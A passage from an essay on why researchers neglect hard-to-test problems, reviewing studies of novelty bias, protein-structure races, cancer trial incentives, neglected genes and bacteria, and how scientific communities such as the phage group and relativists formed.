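The novel papers also tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, than expected. Wang and colleagues therefore warn funders against relying on such indicators. The extra citations came from other fields and not from the paper's own, according to *Bias against novelty in science*, a summary of the study published by the think tank Bruegel. That is unhelpful to a young scientist whose next employer will probably consult people in the same field.

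This finding gives real dates for the deadline in the toy model. But it is a correlation, and readers may be slow to cite a novel paper because they need time to find out whether it is right. In that case, slow testing would partly explain the late reward.

### What reviewers do with novel proposals

Grant reviewers must judge proposals before the research has produced any papers to cite. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition on endocrine disease at an American medical school. Each of 142 reviewers received 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150, all short and without the applicants' names, and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's subject-heading pairs that had never appeared together in the medical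 literature.

The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjustment for the topic, the applicant's publications and the form of the proposal. Most of this difference came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, those with slightly more novelty scored higher, so the reviewers did not object to new ideas as such.

Randomisation does little to strengthen this result, because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. The result also rests on only 689 of the 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, because Boudreau and colleagues lacked details about applicants from outside the university. They think reviewers misjudge ideas outside their existing knowledge, but accept that very novel proposals may really be worse on average.

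In the randomised part of their study, Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant proposals. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and suggest that experts notice more flaws. This fits the idea that reviewers judge what they can check. It doesn't show how reviewers would treat a proposal whose result nobody could check, because nobody sorted the proposals by whether their results could be checked.

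### Racing to publish protein structures

The priority rule can also affect how well people work after they have chosen a problem. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this effect using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The archive is unusually well suited to this because it gives each structure objective quality scores, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve.

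Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting its future citations from what scientists knew before they started. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

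Hill and Stein tested whether quality fell because important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for complexity made little difference. For a better test, they looked at structures from structural genomics groups, which the US government funds to deposit a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of the others. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as a protein's potential rose, as one would expect if racing caused the fall. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which researchers in several fields planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

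Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, which cost about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

This is good evidence that rewards for speed change how scientists work, but not that scientists neglect important problems, since more of them chased the most promising proteins, much as we would expect from Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. I worry less about rushed work in structural biology than I would in a field where results are hard to test, because users of the archive can look up a structure's quality score and see that somebody has cut corners. Without such a score, scientists would presumably be more tempted to rush, and later teams would not know which work to repeat.

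### Why companies run few trials on early cancer

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) comes closest to separating the effect of delay from those of novelty and racing. It relies on the fact that regulators usually want proof that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes longest to show in the least ill patients.

"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" compares two prostate cancer trials whose results were published in 2011. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, a group in which about 20% survive for five years. Investigators followed them for about a year, and the whole trial took three years. The other enrolled men with early-stage cancer, a group in which about 80% survive for five years. That trial needed nine years of follow-up and took 18 years in total. A biotechnology company paid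 for the three-year trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one.

Patents help to explain the difference. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies almost always file before human trials begin. If the trials take three years, the company has 17 years of protected sales, and if they take 18, it has two. Society benefits from the drug for as long as it is useful. Budish and colleagues therefore compare the drug's "effective monopoly life", the years in which the company can expect to sell it without imitators, with its "effective total life", all the years in which people can expect to use it. Both count later years for less. If companies and society discount the future at the same rate, the company's share of the total is

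1 − *δ*^(20 − *t*)

where *t* is the number of years from patent to market, and *δ* is how much a year's use counts relative to the year before, given interest and the risk that a better drug comes along. With *δ* = 0.95, the share is 58% when *t* is 3 and 10% when *t* is 18. If companies are more impatient than society, their share falls faster still. A company may thus drop the drug that would do more good and develop the one that it can sell sooner.

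Budish and colleagues tested whether companies behave like this by counting the trials in a National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011 and matching them to survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread, who had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, compared with about 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, who had a rate of about 70%. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer, while 17,679 were for cancers that had come back after treatment. Across the 201 groups, those with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of patients or the years of life lost.

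### Surrogate endpoints as a cure for delay

Scientists might also run fewer trials on early cancers because they have fewer good ideas for treating them. Researchers can test this explanation using blood cancers, because regulators accept blood cell counts and related measurements in place of survival for leukaemias and lymphomas. These measurements, called surrogate endpoints, can show whether a drug works long before anyone knows how long the patients will live. Among the approved drugs that Budish and colleagues sampled, 92% of those for blood cancers had won approval on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% of those for other cancers.

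Blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials than those with shorter survival. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers, or 60% to 80% more after adjusting for market size. Where patients die quickly and a surrogate endpoint saves little time, the numbers were about the same, which suggests that the difference does not arise simply because blood cancers are easier to treat. Survival improved more for blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, and the advantage was largest where the surrogate saved the most time, so the additional trials seem to have helped patients.

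Budish and colleagues estimate that the longer delays for other cancers cost Americans diagnosed in 2003 about 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 per life-year, the loss comes to $89 billion, though the 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion. The figure measures the value of faster tests rather than the harm done by bad incentives, because even a selfless planner would start more trials if each took less time.

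But a surrogate can mislead. Blood levels of a protein called PSA tend to rise with the extent of a prostate cancer, but the protein does not drive the disease, so lowering it may not help the patient live longer. Researchers therefore have to check the surrogate against the slow outcome. The Framingham Heart Study did much of this for heart disease by following people for decades, and found that high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol were major risk factors. Later trials helped confirm that they could stand in for heart disease itself. Companies have since brought many heart drugs to market by showing that they lower one or the other.

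The Framingham study was possible because researchers could eventually observe who had heart attacks. Surrogate measures therefore solve the problem of late payoffs, but it is much less clear that they help when outcomes can't be checked. If nobody can observe the final outcome, as with failures of AI systems that do not exist yet, nobody can find out whether a surrogate predicts it.

The US government paid for Framingham. Probably no company would have, since its competitors could also have used the results. Scientists who build test systems have a similar problem. In the toy model, with 80 people on the test-poor problem, a test system that raises *k* from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 1.72 to the total value. If all 80 share the credit equally, the builder receives about 0.02. A researcher might therefore leave this work to somebody else, unless colleagues give separate credit for it.

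### Rewards, tests or both?

The cancer trials support both views. To separate them, Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials. Cancers with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public funders have no patent to lose, so the 8.6% decline looks like the effect of slow tests, and the extra decline in private trials looks like the effect of commercial rewards. On that reading, slow tests account for about two-thirds of the decline in private trials.

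Comparing public and private trials gives only a rough idea of how much rewards matter. Budish and colleagues knew the sponsor for only about half the trials. Publicly funded scientists also need results before their next grant application, so rewards may explain some of the decline in public trials too. Many public trials test new uses for existing drugs, so they partly follow what companies have already chosen to develop. Public funders may also be deliberately filling gaps that companies leave, which would make the difference between the two groups larger than incentives alone would produce.

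Cancer prevention shows a similar pattern. All six drugs or vaccines that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer depended either on a surrogate, meaning a result that can be measured sooner than cancer itself, or on publicly funded trials. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, could show that their vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, and did not have to wait for the cancers.

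### Competition also spreads people out

Competition for credit can help spread researchers across problems, a benefit its critics can overlook. If each of the 100 researchers considered only where a first researcher would achieve the most, all of them would choose the testable problem (0.05 against 0.04). When they have to share the credit, a crowded problem becomes less attractive, and if credit follows importance, 75 of them move to the test-poor problem. Some philosophers defend the priority rule for this reason.

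But scientists spread out across different problems only if they gain by doing so. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* cites Kummerfeld and Zollman's argument that risky experiments suffer from free-riding. Each scientist would like someone else to try the risky approach, so that they can use the results if it works. Credit for being first is supposed to reward the person who tries, but it does this badly when recognition takes nine years to arrive.

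The evidence that rewards are to blame is also weaker for how scientists choose problems than for how they carry out the work. Foster and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Boudreau and colleagues all report correlations between novelty and reward, but in each case novel work might do worse at first because it is less reliable or takes longer to check. Hill and Stein have a stronger design, but they studied scientists who had already chosen to determine protein structures.

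Scientists who no longer need credit would make a better test of this view. People with secure jobs and money of their own should move in large numbers to problems that lack good tests if rewards are the main obstacle, but mostly stay where they are if the lack of tests is. The structural genomics groups are the closest case here, and they did more careful work on the promising proteins. But their funders had given them the task of covering many kinds of protein, so their choices are weak evidence of where scientists would go if they were free to choose.

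## The view that researchers are right to leave some problems alone

Even a scientist with a secure job and a private income might avoid a hard-to-test problem because nobody can solve it yet. Many scientists would call that good judgement. In the 1960s the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar described research as "the art of the soluble". He thought good scientists study the most important problems they believe they can solve, because their job is to solve problems, not merely to grapple with them.

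The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a related account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He saw most research as puzzle-solving within a framework that a scientific community shares, which helps scientists choose problems they can assume have a solution. Fitting together pieces from two different jigsaw boxes is difficult, but Kuhn didn't count it as a puzzle because it may have no solution. He thought the same might be true of finding a cure for cancer or achieving a lasting peace.

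Medawar's version is the better defence of neglect, because he thought scientists should consider importance when choosing problems. Kuhn did not think a good puzzle had to be important, and he warned that a framework can cut scientists off from socially important problems that they cannot state as puzzles.

In the toy model, Medawar's advice is correct if the test-poor problem is hard enough. Suppose it is still four times as important as the testable one (*w* = 4), but *k* is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so that all 100 researchers together would have about a 1% chance of solving it. One more researcher then adds the same value on either problem when

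0.05e^(−0.05*n*) = 0.0004e^(−0.0001(100 − *n*))

which gives an *n* of about 97. The best split leaves three people on the more important problem, and a critic who counted heads would wrongly call it neglected.

Nobody knows *k* for a test-poor problem, but a field can at least compare the costs of guessing wrong.

| Researchers on testable / test-poor problem | Total value if *k* = 0.01 | Total value if *k* = 0.0001 |
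|---|---|---|
| 97 / 3 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 20 / 80 | 2.83 | 0.66 |

The field loses 1.72 if it treats a workable problem as hopeless, and 0.33 if it treats a hopeless one as workable. If these were the only options, it should send 80 people to the test-poor problem once it saw at least a 16% chance that the problem was workable. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, and a real field could send ten people first and see what progress they made. Still, the fact that a problem this important probably can't be solved yet is not enough reason to stay away from it.

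### How ambition can divide the work

Medawar's advice has a weakness if everybody follows it in the same way. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

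Kitcher gives each method a chance of success of *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), the same curve as in the toy model. Here *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited staff. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. With *N* chemists and the same *k* for both methods, the best number to put on X-rays is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*

If there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.1, and *p* is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, the best split is 53 or 54 chemists on X-rays and the rest on model-building. The community then has an 89.4% chance of finding the structure, compared with 60% if all 100 use X-rays.

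Kitcher then replaces the high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want only a prize for the discovery. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded method is less attractive. With these numbers, 68 chemists end up using X-rays and 32 using models, and the community's chance of success is 88.7%, almost as high as a perfect planner could achieve.

The argument does not justify abandoning an unpromising idea altogether. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists appeared to have shown that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks science was better off for it, even if the choice was unreasonable for du Toit himself.

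Ambition also works less well when a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher considers a second curve, on which the first few researchers achieve very little. Suppose that each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, and all 100 chemists are using X-rays. Each then has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who left to build models alone would have a chance of about 0.1%, so nobody leaves, although the community would gain if 30 did. On Kitcher's formula, switching benefits each chemist only if at least eight move together. He suggests that laboratory directors could bring about such a move by taking their students with them.

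Two features of Kitcher's model limit how far it applies to problems that are hard to test. First, he assumes that everyone can recognise an answer as right or wrong. If nobody can, the community doesn't know whom to give the prize to. Second, his chemists are choosing between methods for one problem rather than between problems. Kitcher mentions the division of scientists among fields only at the end, as a further question, and notes that the difficulty of retraining may interfere.

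### Why only the first discoverer gets the credit

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the priority rule helps society divide its researchers efficiently. He observes that society usually gets most of the benefit of a discovery the first time somebody makes it, so a second research programme with the same goal is useful mainly because the first might fail. Scientists choose their own programmes by weighing the odds of success against the credit they can expect. As Rubin and Schneider (2021) explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, the rule gives no credit for effort or talent. More scientists therefore join the promising programmes, but some go elsewhere to avoid the crowd.

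Giving latecomers no credit can bring researchers' rewards closer to what they contribute. Suppose that programme A has an 80% chance of making a discovery and programme B has an independent 50% chance. B's success matters to society only when A fails, so B adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points, to the chance of a discovery. If every success earned full credit, B's members would get it 50% of the time. If only the first success counts, and each programme is equally likely to be first when both succeed, they get it 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 30% of the time. The priority rule still gives them more credit than B's contribution warrants, but the excess is 20 percentage points instead of 40.

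Critics have attacked nearly every step of this argument. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, points out that it relies on findings that other scientists can replicate, and that the priority rule discourages them from trying. This objection is especially serious for problems that are hard to test. If nobody can be sure the first success was real, a second team's reaching the same answer is some of the best evidence available, but the rule gives that team no credit.

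Rubin and Schneider object that scientists give credit to whoever they hear about first, who may not be the discoverer. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Her criticism had no impact, but John Bell found the same flaw independently in 1964 and became famous for it. Rubin and Schneider mention many possible reasons, but one difference is that Bell could point to a working theory of the kind von Neumann had ruled out, while Hermann could only argue that such a theory remained possible. Someone who makes progress on a problem before others can check it may wait a long time for credit, or never get it.

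In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) weakened the assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and simulated the results. Under some conditions, the results were the opposite of the original ones. The original models are best taken as proof that self-interested scientists can divide their work well, but we need data to tell whether they actually do.

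### Which human genes scientists study

If researchers neglected problems for good reasons, they would choose what to work on by its importance and current tractability, and would shift their effort when either changed. Human genes are a good test of this because scientists have a nearly complete list of protein-coding genes and have measured many properties even of those that hardly anyone studies.

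Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data to study why most research concentrates on about 2,000 of some 19,000 genes. They had a full set of 430 chemical, physical and biological features for 12,948 genes. They trained a machine learning model on 90% of these genes and used it to predict the number of papers on each of the other 10%, repeating this at least 400 times with different random splits. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship.

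Just 15 of the features gave a correlation of 0.61. They include the length of the gene, the electric charge of its protein, and how much of its RNA and protein is present in various cells and tissues. Stoeger and colleagues argue that such properties made genes easier to experiment on in the 1980s and 1990s, when scientists discovered most of them. Adding the number of papers on the corresponding genes in other species, such as mice and flies, raised the correlation to 0.87. That figure is less informative than it looks, because researchers may study the mouse version of a gene for the same reasons they study the human one.

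Scientists largely kept to these early choices. Genes they had reported on by 1991 made up 16% of all genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. NIH funding followed the same pattern. The features, together with the dates when scientists first described the related genes, predicted funding with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43.

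These findings are consistent with scientists taking importance into account. Some of the 15 features measure how well people or cells tolerate damage to the gene, and poor tolerance is a sign that the gene matters. The most studied genes were also three to five times more likely than the least studied to be sensitive to such damage, or to have a statistical link to a human trait. They received 13 times as much attention, which Stoeger and colleagues consider disproportionate. But the best split in the toy model isn't proportional to importance either, so the mismatch does not by itself prove that scientists are making a mistake.

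The better evidence against sound judgement is that scientists could already study many of the neglected genes. About 27% of the genes had never received the equivalent of one full paper. For 83% of those, public databases already held information that could help someone design an experiment, and for a quarter they held at least three types. One gene, *C1orf106*, had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and turned up unusually often in experiments that compare gene activity. Nobody followed it up until shortly before the study, when researchers found that it helps to stabilise the junctions between cells. Scientists can also work around a gene's difficult properties when they care enough about it. *TERT* is undetectable in most adult tissues, and such genes usually get few papers, but researchers study it heavily because its absence keeps cells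 from multiplying to excess.

Young scientists may have good reason to avoid neglected genes. Stoeger and colleagues sorted authors who did not yet lead a research group by how much attention the genes in their papers had already received. Those who worked on the least studied fifth of genes were less likely to become group leaders later. The differences among the others were much smaller, so working on the most obscure genes seems to hurt careers more than merely avoiding the most popular ones. This is only a correlation, and it may have arisen because less well-connected students ended up with the obscure genes, or because poor tools made the work go badly. But if working on obscure genes does hurt careers, a junior scientist can be right to avoid a gene that the field as a whole should study.

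The NIH offers exploratory research grants that do not require preliminary data, which removes one obstacle to making a project doable. But the research funded by these grants still closely followed the usual pattern, in which 5% of genes account for half the publications.

### Where the neglected genes drop out

Modern methods can examine nearly every gene at once, so scientists no longer have to decide in advance which ones to look at. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used this to find out when obscure genes drop out of research. The experiments might miss these genes, the scientists who ran the experiments might leave them out of the write-up, or later researchers might not study them further.

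They collected 909 studies of four types and compared the "hits", or genes with a statistically significant result, with the genes that the authors named in their titles and abstracts. The 148 studies of gene activity had 18,295 different hits. These were about as well studied as human genes in general, so the experiments were detecting little-studied genes too. But the authors named only 161 of the hits, and these were much better studied than the rest. Papers that cited the 148 studies named 692 of the hits, which were about as well studied as the 161. So most of the selection happened before the results were published.

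An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, so researchers had to choose which hits to mention. Being a hit in at least one experiment is weak evidence of a gene's importance, since 18,295 of roughly 20,000 genes were hits. However, lack of space does not explain why researchers chose familiar genes. Richardson and colleagues found the same preference when they counted only one randomly chosen gene per abstract. For three of the four types of study, including the studies of gene activity, the preference also held when they measured familiarity by papers published before 2003, earlier than any of the experiments.

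They then tested 45 factors that other researchers had suggested as reasons for the choice, and 33 were associated with it in at least one type of study. The strongest yes-or-no factor was whether a public collection stocked a plasmid for the gene. Plasmids are rings of DNA that laboratories use to work with genes. A gene with ready-made tools is easier to follow up, so choosing it may be sound judgement. But laboratories usually make such tools for genes they already study, so the lack of tools may be a result of neglect as well as a cause.

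Fear of being ignored would be a poor reason to avoid obscure genes, because since 2001 papers on less studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. However, Richardson and colleagues found no such advantage for large-scale methods. They also could not test whether researchers avoid these genes because of career prospects or because they doubt that hits from large-scale experiments are reliable. An experienced biologist may ignore an unfamiliar hit because such hits have often turned out to be false, which would be sensible.

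Richardson and colleagues built a tool for finding neglected genes, and an early version led them to *Sfpq*, which nobody had studied in relation to ageing. Cells need it to copy long genes into RNA, and it becomes less active in ageing mice. This suggested that long genes in general become less active with age. The group confirmed the idea in several species and published in December 2022, and two other groups published the same finding within about three months. Because the tool's makers chose this example, it is weak evidence about the average obscure gene, but it shows that at least one neglected gene was not a dead end.

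### Ten species of bacteria

Bacteriology is even more concentrated. In *Ten species comprise half of the bacteriology literature, leaving most species unstudied*, Jensen (2025) counted the PubMed articles that named each of 43,409 species from a database in the title or abstract. Almost 74% of the species had no articles, and ten accounted for half of all articles. *Escherichia coli* alone had 21%, or over 300,000, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *What is a Model Organism?* (2025). Jensen told the society that the imbalance is getting worse.

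The case for concentrating on a few organisms is strong in bacteriology. *E. coli* grows fast, tolerates a wide range of conditions and is easy to alter genetically. Biologists used it to work out the genetic code and how cells switch genes on and off, and much of what they learned applies to other living things. Each project also produces tools and knowledge that make the next one easier. Most other bacteria are hard to grow in a laboratory or have never been grown in one. Several of the most studied species, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, also cause serious disease.

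A variation on the toy model shows how large the benefit of shared tools has to be to justify concentrating on one species. Suppose 100 researchers could study two equally important bacteria, with *k* = 0.01 for each. If they split evenly, the total value is 2(1 − e^(−0.5)), or 0.79. If they all work on one species and learn nothing about the other, they do better only if working together raises *k* above about 0.0155. That 55% increase is plausible for a species with decades of accumulated tools, and a smaller increase is enough if some of the results also apply to the second species.

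*About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli* (2023) reports that biologists have yet to discover what many genes do even in this favourite organism, although most genes in a standard laboratory strain have been mentioned in at least one dedicated article. About 65% of the literature on the strain covers 342 of its genes, roughly 8%. The heavily studied and little-studied genes belong to the same easily handled organism, so difficulty growing or altering it can't explain much of the imbalance.

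Importance and ease of study do not fully explain which species researchers study. *The Prevalence of Species and Strains in the Human Microbiome* (2014) looked at the 100 most abundant species in samples from the human body and found that 64 had 100 or fewer publications. *E. coli*, which is usually scarce in the adult gut, had 292,086. Abundance is only a rough guide to importance, since a common species may do nothing of interest, but it would be hard to know with so few publications.

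The gene studies are good evidence that attention outlasts the reasons for it. The properties that made a gene convenient to study in the 1980s still predict how much scientists study it, even though newer methods have made many other genes accessible. That counts against the idea that present neglect simply reflects a judgement about what scientists can solve today. But, as with the malaria papers, nobody can work out from publication counts how many people *should* study each gene, and scientists have the least evidence about the genes they have never studied.

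## The view that organised communities matter more than tests

Scientists may keep studying the same few genes partly because their colleagues do. A newcomer to a popular gene, unlike someone who picks an obscure one, finds people to learn from, conferences to attend and reviewers who already care about the answer. Some sociologists think this kind of organisation largely determines which subjects grow. If they are right, a hard-to-test problem may stay neglected because nobody has gathered people around it, and a better test alone would not change much.

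### How intellectual movements win

In 2005 the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross published a theory of scientific and intellectual movements, which they defined as collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. As *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) points out, they modelled the theory on the study of political protest. They asked under what social conditions such a movement emerges, wins followers and prestige, and becomes established.

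Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, lists the four conditions they proposed. A movement is more likely to start when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it can get money, jobs and equipment, and if its members can spend time with possible recruits in places such as laboratories and conferences. Its members must also present their ideas in a way that appeals to what other scholars already care about.

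In Frickel's theory, a movement can grow even if nobody can test its ideas, though a good test could help, since it would be a resource and would impress outsiders. He told Muehlhauser that the winning ideas are those whose champions build networks and alliances, and that people are largely mistaken to think the best new ideas drive science. He still thinks new ideas are necessary.

Frickel and Gross drew their conditions from case studies and offered them as a starting point. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to the label "general theory" because Frickel and Gross do not trace how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. Their account also risks being circular. If a movement succeeds by winning followers, we would already expect movements with good access to recruits to succeed.

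### The phage treaty

Nicholas Mullins gave a more detailed account in 1972, based on the biologists who studied phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, describes Mullins's four stages. At first a few scattered scientists come to see a problem in the same way, perhaps without knowing one another. Then they begin to talk regularly and work together in pairs and threes. Next a cluster forms at one or a few institutions, usually with at least three scientists who have doctorates and some students, and outsiders start to call the group by a name. Finally the students find posts elsewhere, and the subject becomes a specialty with its own training and jobs. Mullins thought most groups never get that far. To do so, a group needs a programme of research, an organiser, a place to train students, and some luck.

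Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, organised the phage group. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York, in 1945. It ran for 26 years and had well over 400 students. Of the 130 or so who took it in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Eight people attended Delbrück's first phage meeting, in 1947, and hundreds attended the later ones.

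Nearly a quarter of the students on the summer phage course became specialists, and training programmes in AI alignment hope for something similar. This is weaker evidence for the power of organisation than it seems, because many of the students were presumably already interested in phages when they chose to spend a summer on them.

Phages were also a very fast test system. One particle infects a bacterium, and about 200 come out half an hour later. But until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. HIV vaccine researchers later had a similar problem comparing results from their monkeys. Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty", in which everyone would concentrate on seven phages and a single strain of *E. coli*. The test already existed, but laboratories needed this agreement before they could use each other's results.

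Delbrück supplied the treaty and the course within about a year of each other, so the phage group's history doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that other fields grow in the same way. Harvey complains that Mullins supported his general model with only a few unsystematic examples and did not ask how groups get their money. Hackett, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*, give several reasons why specialties arise, including new instruments, close-knit networks and the attention of influential interest groups, and they think more than one is often needed.

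### Research that outsiders want

People outside science can organise too. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) define undone science as research that social movements or other civic groups consider broadly beneficial, but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. They argue that elites set the agendas of public and private funders, so research tends to follow the interests of privileged groups. Undone science differs from under-allocation because a campaign group can want research that would achieve little.

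One of their cases concerns people who live beside refineries and chemical plants and suspect that the fumes make them ill. Since the mid-1990s some of these residents have used a cheap device, called a bucket, that captures air over a few minutes. This let them take a sample during an accident, when the air seemed worst. Regulators who wanted a broad picture of air quality took 24-hour samples every sixth day.

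Residents of Norco, Louisiana, had their air samples analysed by the regulators' own laboratory method, which gave the results some credibility. After the samples showed very high concentrations of toxic chemicals, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there in 2002. But Louisiana's legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year. When campaigners announced that a sample taken near another refinery contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene, officials replied that a sample taken over a few minutes could not be compared with such an average. The residents had organised themselves and built a test, but they could not get the experts to accept that short peaks were what should be measured.

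In another case, environmental campaigners argued that governments could never test the thousands of chlorinated industrial chemicals one at a time. Frickel and colleagues call such research undoable because both the money and the technical means are lacking. The campaigners therefore gave up on individual tests and presumed the whole class dangerous.

Organised groups can also drive researchers away. In interviews with 41 scientists at leading American universities, some said they avoided experiments on primates for fear of animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers said they avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, because many people considered that goal taboo.

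### General relativity before the quasars

General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, is a better case for separating the effect of a community from the effect of tests, because for decades the theory had few tests and not much of a community. Astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the sun bends starlight, as the theory predicts, but physicists then found few other effects large enough to measure. The theory was marginal in physics from the mid-1920s to the mid-1950s, which the historian Jean Eisenstaedt called its "low-water mark". By 1970 it was one of the most exciting branches of physics.

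The usual story credits astronomers with reviving interest in Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1963 they realised that quasars, which look like faint stars, are extremely distant and therefore enormously bright. Explaining so much energy seemed to require very strong gravity, so physicists needed Einstein's theory. This story fits the view that researchers work on problems they can test. Richard Feynman expressed a similar view in 1962, writing home from a relativity conference in Warsaw, "Because there are no experiments this field is not an active one".

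A team of historians has checked the story by reconstructing who worked with whom. They searched a citation database, Web of Science, for papers on relativity and related subjects, and added names from conference proceedings, dissertations and other sources, which gave them 971 scientists active between 1925 and 1970. They then looked for when a giant component began to form, meaning a single group that includes a large part of the field and whose members are all linked by chains of collaborators. The date depends on which links one counts.

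| Links counted | When the largest group grew sharply |
|---|---|
| Joint papers in Web of Science | 1964–65 |
| Joint papers from all sources | 1961–62 |
| The same, plus collaborations without a joint paper | 1959–60 |
| The same, plus doctoral supervision and early influence | 1959–60 |
| The same, plus working at the same institution at the same time | From 1950–51 |

Web of Science data alone would have supported the usual story that the shift followed the discovery of quasars, but better data show that the shift came first. The historians are most confident in the date of 1959–60, partly because they had expected the links of supervision and influence to move it earlier, and those links did not. They are more cautious about the last row, which assumes that relativists at the same institution talked to one another.

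They also reject the explanation that physics simply had more people after the Second World War. The number of relativists began to rise as soon as the war ended, but the groups did not join up until about 15 years later.

Young researchers who moved between groups created many of the links between them. Arthur Komar, for example, took his doctorate under John Wheeler at Princeton and went to work with Peter Bergmann at Syracuse in 1957. Engelbert Schucking, a West German, arrived at Syracuse in 1961, and the next year he published a paper with Bergmann and the mathematician Ivor Robinson. These three were among the four organisers of the first big conference on relativity and astrophysics, held in 1963 to discuss the new discoveries. Having many students was not enough to connect a group to the others, since two large groups in Paris stayed separate from the main network, and from each other,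 until 1965.

Kitcher's point about critical mass suggests why it might matter whether researchers are connected. Suppose that researchers on the toy model's test-poor problem (*w* = 4) make progress at *k* = 0.01 if at least 30 of them work in contact with one another, and otherwise at *k* = 0.001. As with Kitcher's chemists, nobody would then gain by moving to the problem alone. Thirty researchers in contact would produce a total value of 1.04, compared with only 0.12 for thirty working without contact, a difference that counting heads would not reveal.

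The network study is good evidence that quasars did not start the revival, but weaker evidence that the community did, because tests were improving at the same time. Robert Dicke had been planning precise experiments on gravity at Princeton since the 1950s, and in 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka used a tower at Harvard to measure how gravity changes the frequency of gamma rays. Money from the US Air Force and private patrons also helped. Because quasars were discovered only a few years after the groups had joined up, nobody can say how long the community would have flourished without them.

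Hubert Goenner, a physicist and historian of relativity, argued in 2017 that there had been no low period, which would mean there was no revival to explain. The network data cannot refute him on the quality of the work, since isolated people can write excellent papers, but they show that relativists were few and poorly connected for most of those decades.

### A test that few people wanted

The foundations of quantum mechanics followed nearly the opposite course, because a test existed before most physicists cared about the question. Quantum mechanics predicts experimental results extremely well, but Einstein and others disputed what it implies about the world. They asked whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, which many physicists considered a question for philosophy.

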